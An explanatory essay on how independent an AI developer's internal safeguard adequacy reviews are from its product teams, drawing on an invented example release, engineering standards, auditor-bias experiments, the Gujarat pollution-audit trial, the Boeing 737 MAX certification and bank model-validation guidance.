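# Independence of safeguard adequacy reviews from product teams at AI developers

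## What a safeguard adequacy review is, and what makes a reviewer independent

In a safeguard adequacy review, an AI developer judges whether the safeguards around a model with dangerous capabilities are good enough before releasing it. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of severe harm, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen conversations for misuse, limits on who gets access, or security controls against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's release policy, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

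The people who make this judgment usually work for the developer, which earns money from the release, so outsiders have reason to ask how independent the reviewers are. This is hard to answer because a reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. Software engineers, plant safety engineers and auditors have had to work out which respects matter, and much of the vocabulary for describing independence comes from them.

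### One release, from first test to launch

Larkfield, an invented developer, wants to release a model called L4. The order of events follows OpenAI's framework, but the details and numbers are made up.

Larkfield's evaluation team starts by testing how far L4 could help someone make a biological weapon. The team uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, because at this stage it wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of L4. It finds that L4 gives people with only basic technical training real help towards a known biological threat, well beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. The team sends its results in a capabilities report to a review committee of senior staff, which concludes that L4 has crossed the company's danger threshold and needs safeguards before launch.

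A safeguards team now lists the ways the harm could happen. A novice could jailbreak the model, which means talking it out of its refusals. A user banned by Larkfield could open a new account. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it with no protections. For each route, the team chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a score it must reach. The team trains a classifier to block dangerous answers to jailbreaks and requires it to stop 95% of attempts by hired attackers, and it stops 97%.

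All of this goes into a safeguards report, which the safeguards team sends to the review committee. OpenAI asks for the report to match each route to severe harm with its safeguards, describe how effective those safeguards are, assess the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place), and note any notable limitations of the information.

The committee then carries out the review itself, considering how capable L4 is, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's rules give it three options. It can declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a different kind of release. Under the rules, it should also keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

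Larkfield's committee recommends that the chief executive release L4. The chief executive accepts the residual risk and gives final approval. The product team, the staff responsible for the launch and for L4's revenue, users and release date, can ship the model only after this approval. If evidence later emerges that the safeguards are failing, the company must review them again.

Companies fill these roles differently. OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. At Anthropic, a single Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases together with the chief executive.

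The 97% in Larkfield's report doesn't answer the committee's question, and a distinction from functional safety engineering helps explain why. Engineers in this field work on systems such as those that automatically shut down a chemical plant before it explodes. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from an industry body, distinguishes several kinds of check. An audit establishes whether people followed their procedures. Validation establishes whether the finished system meets its specified requirements. In an assessment, the assessors judge whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient, then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

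A safeguard adequacy review is an assessment in this sense. A classifier that needed 95% and scored 97% has passed validation, but the committee still has to ask whether 95% was a sensible target and whether the hired attackers tried what a real attacker would try. At Larkfield, the same people chose the target and had to meet it.

### Self-review and commercial interest

Self-review, in which people judge work that they or their own team did, is a problem even if the reviewer is honest and has nothing to gain from the launch. Suppose the hired attackers wrote all their prompts in English, and the classifier is much weaker in other languages. Nobody on the safeguards team noticed the gap, because everybody on the team works in English. A senior member of that team who reviews the safeguards report will quite likely miss it for the same reason.

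L4's product manager, by contrast, had no part in building the classifier. The manager might spot the gap at once but have a strong commercial interest in letting it pass, with a launch date next week and a bonus that depends on it.

Commercial pressure and self-review are separate problems, but people often group them as "conflict of interest" and expect one remedy to fix both. If a company cancelled the safeguards team's bonuses, its members would still have the same blind spots, such as thinking only in English. Giving the review to the sales department would eliminate self-review but leave the reviewers under commercial pressure. The most important case in practice is a safety team that sits outside the product group. Such a team may be largely free of commercial pressure, and the company can truthfully say that it is separate, but if the team built the refusal training and the classifiers,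 it is still reviewing its own work.

The standards body IEEE (2005) describes both problems arising when a software developer uses its own staff to check its products. The checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. Peer pressure may affect how aggressively they test. And when the project runs into difficulty, managers may spend the money and time set aside for checking on fixing development problems.

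### Technical, managerial and financial independence

That description comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its requirements and suits its intended use. An advisory annex to the 2004 edition, which IEEE (2025) has since replaced with a new revision, divides independence into three parts.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools where they can. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it first, in case it has an error that would hide errors in the software. Shared tools can cause the same problem in AI reviews. Larkfield counts an attack as stopped when an automated grader finds nothing dangerous in the model's answer. If the grader misses some dangerous answers,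 a reviewer who uses it will also overcount the attacks stopped, even if the attacks are entirely new.

Managerial independence requires the organisation responsible for checking the software to be separate from those that develop it and manage the programme. It also requires that the checkers choose what to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue, and that they report their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without anyone's prior approval. A Larkfield committee that receives a two-hundred-page safeguards report three days before a fixed launch date doesn't have this kind of independence, even if none of its members works for the product team.

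Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for checking, so that nobody can divert the funds or use them to pressure reviewers. According to a National Academies Press publication on software verification, large changes and critical deadlines are a reason to check more, but deadlines and tight budgets can push managers into checking less. IEEE's definition covers only the budget. For AI developers, it makes sense to extend it to reviewers' own pay and wealth, since an employee who holds company shares may gain from a successful launch no matter who controls the review budget.

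IEEE then grades five common arrangements on all three counts.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A body with its own staff and budget that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
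| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, alongside the builders, checking that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Larkfield's committee is at best an internal arrangement. The table's "conditional" is somewhat generous here, because the accompanying text describes all three kinds of independence as compromised when a developer uses its own staff. Insiders do have the advantage of knowing the system, and IEEE accepts an internal arrangement when no degree of independence is specified and that knowledge is worth more than objectivity.

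IEEE rates the stakes on a separate scale of four integrity levels, based on how bad an error's consequences are and how likely the conditions for it are. Loss of human life counts as catastrophic, which puts the error at level 3 or 4 however rare those conditions are. Regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement at level 4, and IEEE considers the modified one appropriate at level 3. The scale is for errors in conventional software, so applying it to an AI model is only an analogy, but by that standard an in-house review of L4 falls short.

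### Authority to stop, and four questions

Checkers with all three of IEEE's kinds of independence have the right to deliver their findings to the people in charge, who can still go ahead anyway. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. IEEE's definitions leave out standing. For AI releases, the clearest form of standing is authority to stop, which is the power to block or delay a launch rather than only advise on it.

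Authority and independence can come apart completely. Larkfield's chief executive has full authority to stop L4 and is probably the least independent person in the building. An outside laboratory that Larkfield hires to attack the classifier may do excellent work of its own and answer to its own managers, while it depends on Larkfield for its fee and has no say over the launch. So it helps to put four separate questions to any arrangement:

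- Did the reviewers do their own analysis?
- Whom do they answer to?
- Who pays them?
- Can they stop a release?

Larkfield's committee read the safeguards team's report and ran no tests of its own. Its members answer to the chief executive, who also runs the product team. Larkfield pays them, partly in shares. They can recommend against a release but can't prevent one. Larkfield followed its procedure exactly, but the committee's independence is weak in all four of these respects.

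### How required separation can rise with the stakes

Requiring an outside reviewer with a veto would be excessive for a minor update to a harmless model. The separation a rule requires can instead increase with the danger, as it does in IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems.

The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the automation company Yokogawa, sets out who may assess a system at each level under the 2010 edition. An independent person is enough at levels 1 and 2, though an independent department is preferable at level 2. Level 3 requires at least an independent department, though an independent organisation is preferable. Level 4 requires an independent organisation.

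The safety consultant James Lynskey gives the reason for the gradient in Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). As risk increases, the assessment has to protect more strongly against self-confirmation bias, and not just against technical error. That is the self-review problem again. Lynskey adds that many organisations find gaps in independence only late in a project, when the assessors already sit inside delivery teams and the reporting lines are hard to change. (Intertek and Yokogawa both sell independent assessments, so neither is a disinterested party on how much of it people need.)

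Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required for functional safety assessment* (2025), a support page that draws on the standard, explains that a company may be able to meet the "independent organisation" requirement with its own people if they are skilled in the work and separate from the main developers in management and other resources. At some companies, even the "independent person" may have to come from outside. On this reading, an AI developer could use an internal level 4 reviewer, but a committee of colleagues would not be enough because the reviewer would need its own management and resources.

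A third edition of the standard is in preparation, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which issues the standard. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains a binding annex with three tables of minimum independence levels, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment.

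OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, but not more independent review. The same internal committee judges the safeguards at every level of danger, and outside testing is optional for the company.

### Where the reviewers sit in the three lines model

Many companies describe their internal checks with the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is management and the operational staff, who deliver the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is accountable to the board and gives it independent assurance about how the other two are working. The IIA's *Statements of Position* records that a new version was issued in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines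 Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that it kept the core structure. At Larkfield, the product team belongs in the first line and the review committee in the second. Internal audit, if Larkfield has any, would examine whether the review process works, but wouldn't decide whether L4 is safe to release.

The safeguards team is harder to place. The new version gives the first line responsibility for designing and operating controls, and a misuse classifier is a control, so the people who build and run it are first line even if they sit far from the product group. If they also judge whether the classifier is good enough, they are doing second-line work on their own control. The governance writer Norman Marks raises the same difficulty about information security departments in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, where he argues that the new definition of the second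 line is so broad that it's no longer clear who belongs in it.

In the earlier version of the model, the IIA held that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. It reserved full independence for internal audit, on the condition that auditors must not make management's decisions or give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for.

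Those conditions are hard to reconcile with the authority to stop a launch. Blocking a launch looks much like a management decision, so a reviewer who gains that power loses some independence in the auditors' sense. This loss can matter in practice. Suppose Larkfield's committee had turned L4 down and told the safeguards team to add a second classifier. When the report came back with the second classifier in it, the committee would have been judging its own advice. It could avoid this by refusing without suggesting a remedy, but then the safeguards team would have to guess what would satisfy it.

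## How a stake in the release biases the judgment

The company whose launch Larkfield's reviewers judge also pays them, partly in its shares. A stake like this can make reviewers willing to accept more risk, and it can also lead them to see less of it. Both effects are hard to police, largely because neither requires anyone to lie.

### How much risk a reviewer will accept

Suppose the committee thinks there is a probability p that L4's safeguards are inadequate. It can approve a model whose safeguards are inadequate, which causes a loss L, or it can hold back a model whose safeguards were fine, which costs D in needless delay. The expected cost of approving is p × L, and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p) × D. Approving is cheaper when p × L is less than (1 − p) × D, and a line of algebra turns this into a limit on p:

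approve when p < D / (D + L)

If a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a needless delay, the committee should release L4 only if it puts the chance of inadequate safeguards below 1%.

D and L measure losses to everybody, but a reviewer inside the company doesn't feel all of them. If L4 helps someone kill thousands of people, most of the loss falls on people who never owned Larkfield shares, and Larkfield can lose no more than it has. A reviewer who bears a tenth of L weighs a D of 1 against a loss of 9.9 and will accept a risk of up to about 9%. If the reviewer also feels delay three times as strongly, say because of a launch bonus, the limit rises to about 23%.

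| Reviewer | Felt cost of needless delay | Felt loss from a wrong approval | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels both costs in full | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Bears a tenth of the loss | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Bears a tenth of the loss and feels delay three times as strongly | 3 | 9.9 | 23% |
| Bears the whole loss but feels a tenth of the delay | 0.1 | 99 | 0.1% |

If a release has a 5% chance of inadequate safeguards, approving it has an expected cost of 4.95 and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.95, counting everybody's costs, so the committee should hold it back. A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss compares about 0.5 with 0.95 and approves. Two people could therefore read the same safeguards report, agree on the 5%, and sign opposite recommendations because they bear different shares of the loss.

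The last row of the table shows that the bias can also run towards caution. Some reviewers will be blamed for a disaster but not thanked for a timely launch, so they would hold back a model with a 0.5% risk even though releasing it is better for everyone taken together. Removing a reviewer's stake in the launch therefore isn't enough to produce good decisions. For a reviewer with no stake in either outcome, the formula gives 0/0, so they must take D and L from somewhere else, such as a written policy.

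A written limit would help with this bias. A committee that only has to declare itself "confident" never has to reveal whether that means 1% or 23%, and its members may not know themselves. If the company fixes the limit beforehand and the reviewers only estimate p, their appetite for risk matters less, but the pressure then moves to the estimate.

### Choosing the favourable analysis

Larkfield's safeguards team has to judge from its hired attackers' transcripts whether its safeguards are adequate. To do so, it must decide whether a half-useful answer counts as a successful attack, whether to count attempts or attackers, and how to treat attackers who gave up after an hour. A competent person could defend more than one answer to each of these questions.

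Suppose a team can choose among five defensible analyses, each of which would wrongly pass a bad safeguard 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will catch the bad safeguard about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A team that runs all five and reports the most favourable one will therefore pass it about 41% of the time.

Every number in that team's report would be true, and the team might not even experience what it did as choosing. An analyst who gets an unwelcome result goes back over the method, finds a debatable step, changes it, and stops looking once the result improves. The welcome result never gets this second look. (Banks that estimate their own risks face the same temptation.)

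The 41% figure is too high because it assumes the five analyses err independently. Analyses of the same transcripts will share some errors, and if they always erred together, the figure would stay at 10%. In a real review, it is probably between the two.

Selection of this kind can mislead even a committee that has no stake in the release and applies the 1% limit faithfully. Suppose the committee initially sees an 8% chance that the classifier is inadequate, and knows that any single analysis passes a good classifier 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. One favourable analysis lowers that chance to just under 1%, so the committee approves. But if the team picked that analysis as the best of five, nearly all good classifiers and 41% of bad ones would have passed, so the chance should be about 3.4%, more than three times the limit.

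The team could remedy this by committing to one analysis before it sees any results, or by reporting all five. If the committee then followed the majority, a bad classifier would get through less than 1% of the time, again assuming the analyses are independent. Requiring a pass on all five would be too strict, since a good classifier would fail at least one of them 41% of the time.

IEEE's account of independence lets checkers choose their own methods. That freedom protects the review when the checkers have no stake in the result, but a team that wants to launch could use it to try five analyses and keep the one that favors release.

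### Bias that auditors do not notice

Besides changing what reviewers accept and report, a stake in the release may change what they believe. The best-known work on this concerns auditors, whom companies hire to check their books. After a run of financial scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed moral seduction theory, which holds that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

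Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. The first used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to accept the company's proposed accounts. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor who was considering buying a stake in it. Auditors hired by the company accepted 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

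The bias amounted to eight percentage points even though the experiment gave the auditors little reason to be biased. The client was imaginary, no fee was at risk, and the auditors didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to guard against bias. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

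The experimenters also had some auditors work out their own accounting before judging the company's, while others judged the company's first. The order made no significant difference. This slightly weakens the case that reviewers can escape bias by doing their own analysis, though working through a short written case is very different from running new tests on a model.

The other two experiments tested whether people can suppress the bias when they have a reason to. The participants weren't auditors, and most were in their twenties. In groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, they negotiated the sale of a fictional company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent first advised their client, then privately gave the experimenter a valuation. The experimenter told the agents to make this valuation as impartial as possible and offered them cash for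 coming close to the professors' figure.

Even in private, the agents' valuations favored the side they represented. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. They knew their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

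In the second experiment, some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped for future business from the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups in the private valuations. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and some never met their client, yet the private valuations still favored the client. Working for one side seems to have been enough to bias the agents' judgment. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for a position find the arguments for it easier to recall, so those arguments keep influencing them after they have stopped arguing.

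If this is right, an AI developer can't make its reviewers neutral just by paying them a fixed salary. It would also have to change whom they see themselves as working for, which is closer to managerial than to financial independence. But I would not put much weight on the finding about pay. The second experiment split 56 agents among three kinds of pay, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the sums were a few dollars. We can infer very little from it about an employee whose shares might be worth millions.

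### The Gujarat trial

Laboratory studies do not show whether changing who appoints and pays a reviewer would improve real reviews. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the report went to both the factory and the regulator. An outside laboratory paid by an AI developer is in much the same position. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, even though auditors needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator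 could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

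| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The research team, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever plant and auditor agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |

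Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to remeasure pollution at a sample of plants under the existing system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported and remeasured pollution in both groups.

Under the existing system, the auditors had been making up readings. They reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% were actually in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

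The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one.

Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system relative to the others, mostly through cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues suggest that honest reports changed behaviour at these plants because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a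 plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit.

The plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks all together, so this trial doesn't prove that reviewers should not take money from those they review. Weaker evidence on the separate parts favours checking the reviewer's work and attaching consequences to it. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began in the second year, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their plants. Neither finding isolates the effect of who pays. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another because, for example, without rechecks a plant could bribe the auditor whom the regulator had assigned.

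Accuracy pay appears to have worked in Gujarat, but people paid to be accurate in the laboratory experiments stayed biased. Two differences can explain this. Many of Gujarat's auditors knew that their readings were false and could stop inventing them once honesty paid better, while the agents in the laboratory believed their own valuations. The Gujarat researchers also showed each auditor how the formula rated their first-year readings before any money depended on the rating, whereas the laboratory agents had no chance to learn from a score.

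An AI developer could copy most of this package by assigning reviewers instead of letting the launch team pick them, paying them from a separate budget, and having a second group repeat a random fifth of the tests. Scoring the reviewers' accuracy would be harder. A college can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later and get close to the true value. Repeating a jailbreak test shows whether the first team reported its results honestly, but not whether the test resembled what a real attacker would do.

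### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a closer parallel to an in-house safeguards review, because American law lets an aircraft maker's employees judge whether its aircraft meet the rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account of how the aircraft passed its review is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

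The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has delegated parts of the work to people in the industry for more than fifty years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA contact. A programme created in 2005 let it delegate to a whole company instead. Boeing then appointed, paid and supervised its own unit of about 1,500 authorised representatives, who acted for the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would receive fewer enquiries. The FAA office that oversaw the arrangement had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

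The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep novel and safety-critical work for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91.

The delegated items included MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

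Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the problems. In 2016 one of them questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into it, decided it broke no requirement, and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard of the concern. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The slow response should have undermined Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react. No representative told the FAA about it, because no rule specifically required it.

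The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes another case from 2013, in which a representative approved a plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyers replied that those at the meeting had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the record, the name was for internal use.

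In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's list of findings describes the 39% as having experienced pressure, and DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, dropped the word "potential" in a letter to colleagues. Under any of these wordings, the figure counts people who felt pressure and doesn't show how many held back a finding. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. The FAA took the issue more seriously after the crashes, and sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible pressure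 on the representatives, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

The FAA's own staff were also subject to outside pressure, even though they didn't work for Boeing. According to the committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of those who received the survey responded.

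There is a case for delegation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The committee examined only Boeing's unit, and did so because two aircraft had crashed, so its investigation can show how delegation failed there but not how often delegation fails.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers can still employ and pay the people who certify their aircraft. But the FAA must now approve each new member of a design company's certification unit, and it is illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with a member's work. Interference includes making threats and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can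 operate safety-critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how humans will respond.

Most of these changes concern whom the representatives answer to and what the regulator learns, and Congress did not change the representatives' pay. This focus fits the case fairly well, since the FAA had full authority to stop the MAX throughout but lacked the information that might have led it to do so.

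### What separation costs in knowledge

The main objection to separating reviewers from the company is that they will know less. The people who built L4's classifier know where it is weak. An outside reviewer might need a month to learn what they could explain in an afternoon, and might never find the worst weaknesses. Boeing's case partly supports this objection. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification for the FAA thought the agency's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the plane because they had been so little involved.

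An insider's greater knowledge only helps if it reaches the person who decides. Suppose an insider finds 90% of the flaws in a set of safeguards, and an outsider finds 60% and reports them all. If the insider suppresses a third of what they find, the decision-maker learns of 60% of the flaws, the same as from the outsider. If the insider suppresses more than that, the decision-maker learns of fewer flaws than the outsider would have reported.

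Even that comparison is too favorable to the insider, because it treats all flaws alike. A reviewer is most tempted to leave out the flaws that would delay the launch, and those are likely to be the serious ones.

Estimates of the share of failures that reviewers suppress vary widely with the setting and fall on both sides of the one-third line. In the experiment with professional auditors, those working for the investor rejected 79% of the accounts and those working for the company rejected 71%. If the investor's auditors were right, the company's auditors let through about a tenth of what they should have caught. At that rate the insider is still clearly the better reviewer. In Gujarat, the figures imply that auditors under the old system failed to report about two thirds of the readings over the limit, and nearly nine in ten for particulates. Under the new system the share was about one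 in seven. These are rough calculations that net off errors in opposite directions.

An AI developer's reviewers probably fall somewhere between these cases, because they have more at stake than auditors reading invented cases and work under more scrutiny than Gujarat's auditors did before the reform. These studies don't narrow the range further. None of them measured the other rate, how many flaws insiders and outsiders find when they examine the same system, so the 90% and the 60% are only illustrations.

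A developer can use both an insider and an outsider. If the insider suppresses half of what they find, the decision-maker learns of 45% of the flaws. Adding an outsider who independently finds 60% raises that to 78%, which is better than the outsider alone. If the insider also has to hand over all test results, including the awkward ones, the outsider should find more than 60%. The representatives at Boeing had the simulator result that the FAA needed, and a duty to pass it on would not have reduced what they knew.

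A company may also be able to give reviewers some separation from product teams without using outside reviewers. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so the surveillance team apparently still had the knowledge it needed despite being separate from the business side.

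## Independent model validation in banks

Banks have employed people to check their colleagues' risk estimates for more than twenty years, and banking supervisors publish guidance on how separate the checkers should be from those colleagues. In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a trading desk could lose in a day. Banks call the check model validation. "Validation" is a broader term here than in functional safety, because a bank's validators also judge whether the model suits its purpose, which safety engineers would call an assessment.

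### Why a bank's own estimates need checking

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Regulators let some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. For example, a bank might have $1 billion of corporate loans with two and a half years left to run, and expect to lose 45% of what any defaulting borrower owed. Under the formula in the international Basel rules, it needs about $74 million of capital if its model estimates that 1% of the borrowers will default within a year, but about $56 million if the estimate is 0.5%. The lower estimate lets the bank lend elsewhere or pay out $18 million more, even though the borrowers are the same.

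Traders have a similar reason to want risk estimates to be low. A bank usually caps a trading desk's value-at-risk (VaR), the loss the desk should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. If a new model halves the desk's estimated VaR, the desk can roughly double its positions before reaching the cap.

The unit that profits from a low estimate also tends to build or shape the model, because its staff know the products best. When they assess the model, they are judging their own work and have a commercial interest in the result.

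In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, observed that managers may question a model that hurts their results but are less likely to question one that gives them an advantage. Managers therefore complain about a model that overstates risk, and it gets fixed, while one that understates risk can stay in use for years even if nobody acts dishonestly.

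### From development to internal audit

Suppose a lending unit wants to replace the model that gave 1% with the one that gives 0.5%. Under the 2011 guidance, the developers first write down what the model is for. They then document their data, assumptions and method, and test how the model behaves in both ordinary and unusual conditions.

The validators then review this evidence, normally before the bank first uses the model, and run further tests of their own where needed. They might compare the model with a rival model, or change an input slightly to see whether the output jumps. Here they notice that every loan in the data dates from a five-year period of economic growth, so the model was built without any data from a recession.

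The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to prohibit the use of a model with a significant flaw, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the flaw was fixed. They told banks to reject a model whose flaws were too severe to fix. In response to the finding, this bank approves the model for small loans only, adds 0.3 percentage points to every estimate, and gives the lending unit six months to rebuild the model with recession data.

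Once the model is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with actual defaults. It also tracks overrides, the cases in which loan officers ignore the model. If they override it often and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding. Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, checks that the validation process is rigorous and that people follow it, but doesn't repeat the validation.

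These validators do better on the four questions than Larkfield's committee did. They do their own analysis and report to someone outside the lending unit, often a chief risk officer. But the bank still pays them, and a poor year for lending may mean a smaller bonus pool for everyone. Their authority to stop a model varies. In some banks they can only make a recommendation, and a separate committee or executive decides whether to approve the model.

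### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and OCC built the 2011 guidance around effective challenge, which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are further removed from development and when pay and culture reward criticism. They need enough technical skill to find the flaws, and enough influence to get them fixed. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from senior management. The supervisors suggested checking for influence by finding actual cases where the bank had changed a model because of validation.

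The supervisors said validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. But they added that independence is "not an end in itself" and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work of its own. Banks could tie validators' pay and performance reviews directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were.

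On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and calls for expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing to bring about change. It recognises that development and validation groups can have conflicting incentives when they are in different reporting lines, and recommends clear roles and accountability. But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and it no longer mentions validators' pay. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the agencies have de-emphasised independence, contrasting the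 new text with the old one's detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers.

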